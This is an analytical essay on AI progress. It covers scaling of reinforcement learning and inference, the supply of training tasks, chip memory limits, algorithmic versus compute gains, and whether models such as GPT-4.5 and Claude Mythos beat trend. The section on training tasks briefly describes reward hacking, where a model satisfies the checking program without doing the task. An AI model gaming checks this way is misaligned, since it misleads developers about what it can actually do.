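Reinforcement learning could grow quickly without adding much to total training compute only while it used far less compute than pretraining. Once the two stages use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. xAI appears to have reached this point in July 2025, since a chart from its launch of Grok 4 showed the two stages at about the same size. Beyond this point, scaling up reinforcement learning requires bigger clusters, just as pretraining does, and so depends on the supply of chips.

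### Predicting the returns

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large study of how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. They found that a model's success rate on unseen problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

share of total gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that delivers half of the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run has 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The same tenfold increase can therefore be worth 41% of the total gain or only 8%, depending on where the run starts.

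The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This forecast covered a doubling of compute, whereas researchers have extrapolated pretraining loss over a hundredfold increase. The whole run used at most about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

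The ceiling of the curve depends on the method, so more compute cannot make up for a poor one. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. In one case, using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced slight differences between the probabilities that generators and trainers computed for the same tokens. Repeated runs differed by only about 2 points, so the improvement was real. Developers who use the faster low-precision arithmetic of newer chips for reinforcement learning could therefore lower the ceiling.

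Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) connect these returns to pretraining in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the budget, from about 20% to 28% over the range of models in their calculation. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

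If this holds at the frontier, a larger pretraining run gives reinforcement learning both a better starting point and faster improvement. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. However, both results come from models far smaller than today's best.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial model's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps, including on tasks the model had not trained on. Such a line has no ceiling, but it could be the middle of an S-curve that would level off with more training. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a similar line could predict an agent's performance over a hundredfold increase in compute.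 *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both the line and the S-curve on language models and found that the reliability of forecasts varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

### Thinking for longer

A finished model can also do better by using more compute on each question. It can reason at greater length, make several attempts or work as several agents in parallel. When OpenAI launched o1, it published a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against this inference compute. A hundredfold increase took the score from about 20% to 80%, or roughly 30 points for each tenfold increase. Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a Claude model on AIME and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI improved at about the same rate. For other combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier.

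A new chip can raise scores without a new training run, because it makes long answers cheaper. If the GB200 provides 1.76 times as much computing per dollar as the H100, a user with a fixed budget gets 1.76 times as many tokens. If a test score rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, that adds about 7 points. The gain shrinks as scores approach 100%, and it applies only to problems where extra thinking helps.

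Ord compared this with another chart from the same launch, in which a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope of the first chart, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. The later model o3, with ten times as much reinforcement learning, matched o1 using about a third as many tokens, as Ord's rule predicts.

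Ord also made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Earlier studies had estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. On Ord's rule, matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. One reason may be that reinforcement learning marks a long answer only once, as right or wrong, while pretraining corrects the model on every token. In November 2025, Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning might bring another jump or two, and that most later gains would have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

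Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without full labels. The reinforcement learning method also makes a large difference. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older standard one. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

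Long reasoning becomes cheaper over time. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December, at about a third of the total cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this comes from training models to reason more concisely. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. It then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

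Ord's estimate is best read as describing OpenAI's early methods on one kind of mathematics test. The index was still rising at 14 points a year in November 2026, a year after Ord's warning, so the expected slowdown had not appeared there. But developers had also enlarged their pretraining runs and improved their methods, so the rise does not show that the returns to reinforcement learning are good.

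### The supply of training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check and that the model sometimes fails. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* puts a typical benchmark for AI agents at a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a sense of how many tasks a large run might use. It assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

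64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

A developer that spent $1 billion on a run this way would need about 2 million tasks if it used each one once. Mechanize sells such tasks and argues that developers should pay more for good ones, so it has an interest in the result. Its price per token may also be well above a developer's own cost, in which case the run would need even more tasks. Developers can reuse tasks, as Khatri and colleagues did when they went through a set of 53,000 mathematics problems several times. But a model learns little from a problem it nearly always solves, and Khatri and colleagues got better results by dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

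A training run needs fewer tasks when they are longer, but longer tasks use up compute quickly. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that the transcripts of models' work are getting five times longer each year. If compute for reinforcement learning also grew fivefold a year, developers could run only as many attempts each year as the year before.

It is harder to improve the quality of reinforcement learning tasks than to produce more of them. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the companies that build tasks for them. A leading concern was reward hacking, where a model satisfies the checking program without doing the task. Preventing it takes repeated testing and correction. Developers seem willing to pay for this work. The FAQ cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments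 in a year.

Developers also need training tasks from many fields, because skills learned in one field do not transfer reliably to others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help in every other field. More chips alone would therefore do little to improve models in a field that lacks good tasks.

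### The case for a jump from larger memory

The best hardware-based argument for a jump is about memory. To generate text, a group of chips must hold the model's parameters, plus a cache of intermediate results for each answer in progress. The cache grows with the length of the answer, so reasoning models, which write long answers, need a lot of room for it. The table shows the largest model that fits in one scale-up system if 8-bit parameters take up half of its memory.

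| Scale-up system | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.32 trillion parameters |
| 72 GB200s | 13.4 TB | 6.7 trillion parameters |
| 72 GB300s or Rubins | 20.7 TB | 10.4 trillion parameters |

Hopper clusters could pretrain models that were much too large for a Hopper server. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s for three months, using 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the best model has about 0.9 trillion active parameters and 7.3 trillion in total. Those parameters take up just over half the memory of one GB200 rack. Storing them on H100 servers, with the same room for the cache, would take 23 servers.

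Spreading the model over so many servers makes it slow. If each server holds some of the model's layers, every token has to pass through all 23 servers in turn. An H100 takes at least 20 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so reading the parameters takes about 10 milliseconds per server. With the time to read the cache, the total is 0.24 seconds per token. A single GB200 rack needs about 0.024 seconds. An answer of 50,000 tokens would take 3.3 hours on the H100s and 20 minutes on the rack. Predicting several tokens at once would speed up both.

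Reinforcement learning makes the delay worse because it needs thousands of rounds of answers. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. If every step waited for one 50,000-token answer, generation would take 2.8 years on the H100s and 103 days on the GB200 rack. Developers can shorten both times by generating answers a few steps ahead of training, but the tenfold difference remains.

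A developer with only Hopper chips might therefore pretrain a very large model but be unable to do much reinforcement learning on it or serve it at an acceptable speed and price. When Blackwell racks arrive, the same model becomes usable, and capability could rise quickly without more pretraining compute. The chess results support this reasoning because they suggest a better pretrained model also gains more from reinforcement learning.

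The argument is weaker if splitting a model between servers slows it down less than in this example. Engineers can instead spread the experts in each layer over many servers, as DeepSeek has done, and accept more traffic over slower links. Storing parameters at 4 bits would halve the number of servers needed. The argument also applies mainly to companies that relied on NVIDIA. Google's TPUs already worked in much larger groups, so Google had less to gain from Blackwell's racks.

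This argument would be wrong if a developer served a multi-trillion-parameter model with long reasoning on Hopper servers at a competitive price, if the leading models built for Blackwell turned out to be no larger than their predecessors, or if large models gained no more from reinforcement learning than small ones. Developers publish too little about model sizes and costs for outsiders to check most of these conditions.

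Little public evidence supports the argument so far. OpenAI did not release a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 when GB200 racks became available, and instead focused on the smaller GPT-5. Epoch AI describes the index's rise since September 2024 as linear, so there was no obvious second acceleration when the racks came into use. The benefit could have been small, or spread over many releases as companies installed the racks.

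Rubin's first racks hold about 1.5 times as much memory as a GB200 rack, a much smaller increase than the 21-fold one from an H100 server to a GB200 rack. Rubin also reads its memory nearly twice as fast as the GB200, which makes it more practical to run a model across several racks. But the models that developers can afford to pretrain already fit in one or two Blackwell racks, so Blackwell has removed the main obstacle, Hopper's limited memory.

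## How much progress comes from better methods instead of more compute?

Better methods probably account for between 30% and 70% of recent progress, and growth in training compute for the rest. The range is wide because outsiders cannot observe the two separately. The split matters for predictions about chips because a larger training run adds less by itself if methods produced more of the past progress.

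### Causes that grew together

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but other inputs have grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that leading developers' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of chips 3.3-fold. Datasets have also become larger and cleaner. A chart of capability against compute would therefore show a close relationship even if much of the gain came from other causes.

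Researchers put compute and methods on one scale by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

The efficiency gain from better methods is how many times more compute the old methods would need for the same result. Methods here include data as well as designs and training procedures. Suppose a developer used 10^26 FLOP last year and uses 5 × 10^26 this year, with new methods that need a third as much compute. Last year's methods would need 3 × 5 × 10^26, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, to match this year's result, so effective compute has grown 15-fold. Compute's share of that growth is log(5) / log(15), or 59%.

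The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year. If it rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the value of a tenfold larger run depends on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share of progress | Index points from tenfold compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 100% | 20 |
| 2× | 10× | 70% | 14 |
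| 3× | 15× | 59% | 12 |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 8 |
| 50× | 250× | 29% | 6 |

A forecaster who ignored improvements in methods would expect a tenfold larger run to add 20 points, or 17 months of progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same run adds only 8 points, or 7 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold a year as its best guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

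### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of progress in pretraining methods. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of text. They then adapted the 2022 scaling formula by treating better methods as if they enlarged both the model and its dataset:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years), effective data = D × e^(b × years).

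Compute is about 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln(2) / (a + b) years. If a and b were both 0.5, for example, it would halve every 8.3 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halved about every 8 months, close to a threefold improvement each year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods did over the period.

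The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Epoch AI now calls this "clearly false" and cites a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues tested versions without this assumption, and some fitted the data almost as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the assumption is true.

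*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark scores instead of loss and made the same assumption about scale. Its main estimate was sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times across model families.

Such high rates are hard to explain by better designs alone. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the improvement may have come from better data, and that some methods may save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs.

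### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular improvements. They compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an earlier design that processes text one token at a time. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

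The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
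| All other changes counted | 2.6× |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They still made up most of it when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. However, Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs involves extrapolating compute about 100,000-fold. Their work also stops at methods from 2023, so it does not cover reasoning models.

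When a method saves more compute at larger scales, it is difficult to separate the progress due to methods from the progress due to compute. Suppose that a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^24 FLOP, 6 at 10^25 and 18 at 10^26. A developer adopts it and then trains larger and larger models without changing its methods again. Those methods seem to become three times as efficient with each tenfold increase in compute when compared with the old design, but show no improvement when compared with the new one. In a real example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute increases, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

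If most past gains came from methods whose benefit grows with scale, measured progress in methods would slow once compute stopped growing. But adding a bonus for these methods to the scaling-law estimate for a larger run would count their benefit twice. Researchers fit scaling laws to current designs, so the one-third cut in reducible loss from tenfold compute already includes that benefit.

### Comparing models at equal compute

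A more direct test compares models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, though both used about the same training compute. Epoch AI says this implies a two- to fivefold yearly improvement in methods.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) statistically related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. They treated any remaining variation in scores as specific to the model. Ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%.

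They then broke down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start, to GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. After adjusting for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%.

| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Developers' own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
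| Total, from unrounded figures | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The weak point is their figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, a LifeArchitect.ai estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 7 to 40 times as large as Epoch AI's hardware-based estimates. With Epoch AI's figures and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.7 to 2.3 instead of 2.9, and about half or more of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Compute would still be the largest cause, as Mertens and colleagues also found when they left out all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates.

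Two other results are reasons for caution about how much compute helps. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, enough to go from 50% to 61%. Errors in the compute estimates could partly explain the smaller effect. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on compute.

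Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold in about a year and a half, and essentially all of that gain came by mid-2024. Among the major developers, the smallest model to reach an adjusted score of 15% needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of a typical small developer, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

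Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from data. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of using synthetic text to reach a given ability with less training compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) makes a similar argument about Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 does better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 can probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums. Some of the measured improvement therefore comes from training models on material closer to the tests.

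Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model design. They trained models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the newest data and recipe made training about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year. That is much less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

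Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from both good and poor text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. As training runs grow, they can become unstable, run out of memory or need faster communication between chips than the hardware can provide. Much of the research removed these obstacles, so its main benefit was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

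### More chips also produce better methods

Developers need compute to find better methods. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

Small experiments are often misleading, because many gains shrink as models grow and others appear only in large models. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Developers therefore have to test ideas at sizes not too far below the frontier. If each test uses 1% of the compute of the largest run, 100 tests use as much compute as that run, and when the run grows tenfold, each test needs ten times as much compute too.

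Cunningham and colleagues give a way to estimate how much methods depend on these inputs. They measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. As a rough illustration, suppose that a third of spending goes to staff, who grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to experiment compute, which grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows

2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3-fold a year.

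If methods also improve threefold a year, each doubling of effort roughly doubles efficiency. If experiment compute stopped growing while staff kept growing at the same rate, effort would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and progress in methods would eventually slow to match. This result depends heavily on how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this.

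New chips can therefore raise capability even if a developer never uses them for a larger training run. This effect is probably gradual, because developers run experiments all the time and apply the results to many later models.

### Can research replace chips?

One side of the debate thinks compute is the main source of progress and research is the work needed to use it. Writing ten times as much code does not make data centres open sooner. On this view, when a much better model such as Claude Mythos appears, it is most likely better because it is larger, and faster coding inside the company is more a result of the improvement than its cause. METR's time-horizon trend has been steady, which fits this view because training compute has also grown steadily.

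Others argue that research can substitute for compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is only about a year behind. GPT-5 is the clearest example, because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its 2026 article without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than designs whose benefits depend on scale.

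Both sides accept that research may have to wait for experiment compute, and they disagree largely about how much this limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents launched. That figure has been rising and could reach 15%, but for now better methods depend on more chips and people.

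Compute probably matters most in pretraining, where the largest design gains seem to need scale. Developers have made large gains in data and post-training without a larger training run, so better methods can most plausibly replace compute there.

### How quickly an advantage from compute fades

The falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score shows how quickly others can match a leading model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

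Rates vary widely with the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of 3-fold a year on one mathematics test, 24-fold on another, and 10- to 1,000-fold across a wider set. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

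Better hardware explains only part of the 13-fold yearly fall in price. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year. New chips are also better at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, which implies a further gain of about 1.8-fold. Dividing 13 by both factors leaves roughly a fivefold yearly fall to be explained by smaller models, better methods, better software and changes in profit margins.

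A developer that makes the best use of ten times as much training compute builds a model about 3.2 times as large, so each token costs about 3.2 times as much to produce. Costs falling 13-fold a year cancel that increase in five to six months, or in about three months at the faster initial rate.

The cost of matching GPT-6 Astra fell even faster. In November 2026, two months after Astra's release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. This is a single comparison between two models from the same company, and Astra may not have been the cheapest way to reach that score even when it was new. Still, it suggests that a lead gained from a very large training run may last only months before a much cheaper model catches up.

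When a newer model matches an older one with less training compute, the older model's large training run may still have been necessary, because developers may have trained the newer model on the older one's output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it makes distillation look like a huge improvement in methods, even though the larger model had to be trained first.

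Distillation also helps less at the frontier than it does for smaller models, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute, but a developer with another 10^25 FLOP has no stronger model to distill. OpenAI has not said how it trained GPT-6.2 Sol, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its low cost came from better methods and how much from distilling Astra or another large model.

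## Did the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 beat the trend?

Of the leading releases of 2025 and 2026, Claude Mythos Preview most plausibly beat the trend. It was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier progress, but only a month or two ahead of the industry as a whole. Anthropic has not disclosed which chips it used to train the model. GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra came from much larger training runs, but neither was clearly above trend in general capability.

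What we can learn about chips from a model release depends on whether its training run was much larger than earlier ones and whether it used Blackwell, the new chip generation of 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Released | Much larger run? | On Blackwell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes, about ten times GPT-4's pretraining | No, probably Hopper | On trend for its compute |
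| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | No known large increase | Yes, entirely | No visible jump |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably, but unconfirmed | Unknown | Above Anthropic's trend, slightly above the industry's |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes, OpenAI's largest | Yes | Very large gains on some tests, almost none on others |

If larger runs produce jumps, GPT-4.5 and Astra should stand out. If new chips produce jumps without larger runs, GPT-5.3-Codex should.

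### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 scored about as well as its training compute predicted, although many people found it disappointing. The evidence comes from tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much extra pretraining helps. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumed that Meta's methods had barely changed and that the larger models did better mainly because Meta used more compute to train them.

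tmychow related the eight models' benchmark scores to their compute and extended the relationship to GPT-4.5, assuming a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5's actual scores matched the prediction or beat it. A second calculation started from GPT-4's scores and added the expected effect of tenfold compute and two years of better methods, at a fourfold improvement each year. The result was very similar.

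Epoch AI's hardware-based estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from 1 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the top of that range, the Llama relationship would predict higher scores, which GPT-4.5 might not have reached. One reader also objected that post-training had become more effective between GPT generations, and perhaps more focused on the tests people care about. Outsiders cannot test the models as they were before post-training, so some of the gain that tmychow credits to pretraining may have come from post-training instead.

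GPT-4.5 disappointed people largely because they compared it with models newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 and far outscored it on most benchmarks. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 were a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size, with comparable or better performance. Users had therefore already benefited from two years of better training methods in smaller models. OpenAI's launch video highlighted how little GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o and showed it performing worse than o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

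GPT-4.5's training run was also not especially large for its date. The model came out 23 months after GPT-4, and fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by about 22 over that period. A tenfold increase was less than half of that, and even the top of Epoch AI's range would have been only slightly above 22-fold. Someone who expected capability to follow compute therefore had no reason to expect an above-trend gain from GPT-4.5.

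The GPT-4.5 release supports the claim that more pretraining compute makes better models. It also shows that a tenfold larger run does not guarantee a jump in capability that users will notice, even with newer chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s and probably used the newer H100s for GPT-4.5.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest thing to a test of the effect of new chips alone. OpenAI trained it entirely on GB200 racks, with no known large increase in training compute, and released it two months after GPT-5.2.

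NVIDIA describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning ability of GPT-5.2, while running 25% faster. It set records on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which test coding and computing, and did well on OSWorld (computer use) and GDPval (professional tasks). The records are weak evidence of a jump because leading models should keep setting them even when progress stays on trend. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two months of ordinary progress would have added about 2.3 points.

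NVIDIA does not give the scores, so we can't tell from its account whether the model gained more than that. NVIDIA sells the chips and had a strong incentive to advertise a large gain in capability, but it quantified only the improvement in speed. That fits the view that a new chip first makes training and serving cheaper and affects capability later, through larger runs and more experiments.

The test is seriously limited because a developer that moves its training to unfamiliar hardware may prefer to start with a run of ordinary size. The release is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI could do with a larger run on Blackwell. NVIDIA also does not say whether OpenAI pretrained a new model or built on one it already had.

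### Claude Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model tracks the company's progress with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of those benchmarks have results for both Anthropic's models and other developers', so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

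Anthropic's best models had followed a nearly straight line, rising about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error. Both figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, as quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*.

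Anthropic also reported the result as a change in speed. It drew one line through its earlier models and another through its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The answer was anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. People have quoted the higher figure as a fourfold acceleration, but the range comes mainly from spreading one model's gain over shorter or longer periods. If the previous model was on the old line, the ratio is

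1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × t),

where t is the length of the later period in years. For two months the ratio is about 3.6, and for six months it is about 1.85. These are close to the two ends of Anthropic's range, although both describe the same 5.8 points. The distance above the line is the more useful number because it does not depend on where the analyst puts the break.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above trend, but with quite large error bars. It found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which widened the error in the model's score, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

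After this gain, progress seems to have continued at its earlier rate. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview at 158.9 and Claude Mythos 5, released two months later, at 161.3. The 2.4-point difference is almost exactly what the earlier rate would produce in two months. Anthropic concluded that capability was growing at the same rate as it had since Claude 3 Opus, but from a higher level since Mythos Preview. The next pair of models, in September 2026, stayed on this higher trend line, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

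Anthropic's Opus models stayed on the earlier trend. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 evaluations, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Only the Mythos models rose above the trend, in a single shift. If a step change means a gain above the existing trend, Mythos Preview was one for Anthropic, but it did not speed up later progress.

### What caused the Mythos gain?

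Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It showed some of those details to outside reviewers.

Anthropic gave three further reasons for doubting that AI had driven the acceleration. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from older and weaker models. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since researchers still need compute to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic also checked early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself and found that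 the contributions were real but smaller than first reported.

All of this shows whether humans or AI did the research, but not whether the gain came from research or from compute. Anthropic's statement could still be true if its researchers worked out how to train a larger model successfully and that model then benefited from its size.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reads the gain in this way. Mythos is a larger model than Opus or Sonnet, so it should be above a trend that runs through smaller models. When Opus 4.7 then came out almost exactly on the old line, thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as further evidence that the Mythos models' extra size explained the difference. A general improvement in methods would probably have lifted the Opus models too. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the improvement might have come too late for Opus 4.7 or might help only large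 models.

A larger run could plausibly explain a gain of this size. If methods improve three- to tenfold a year, tenfold compute alone adds roughly 8 to 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Assuming a point on Anthropic's version represents about the same improvement, a gain of 5.8 points would require a run three to five times larger than Anthropic's trend implied. Anthropic has not disclosed the compute for any of these models, so outsiders cannot check this.

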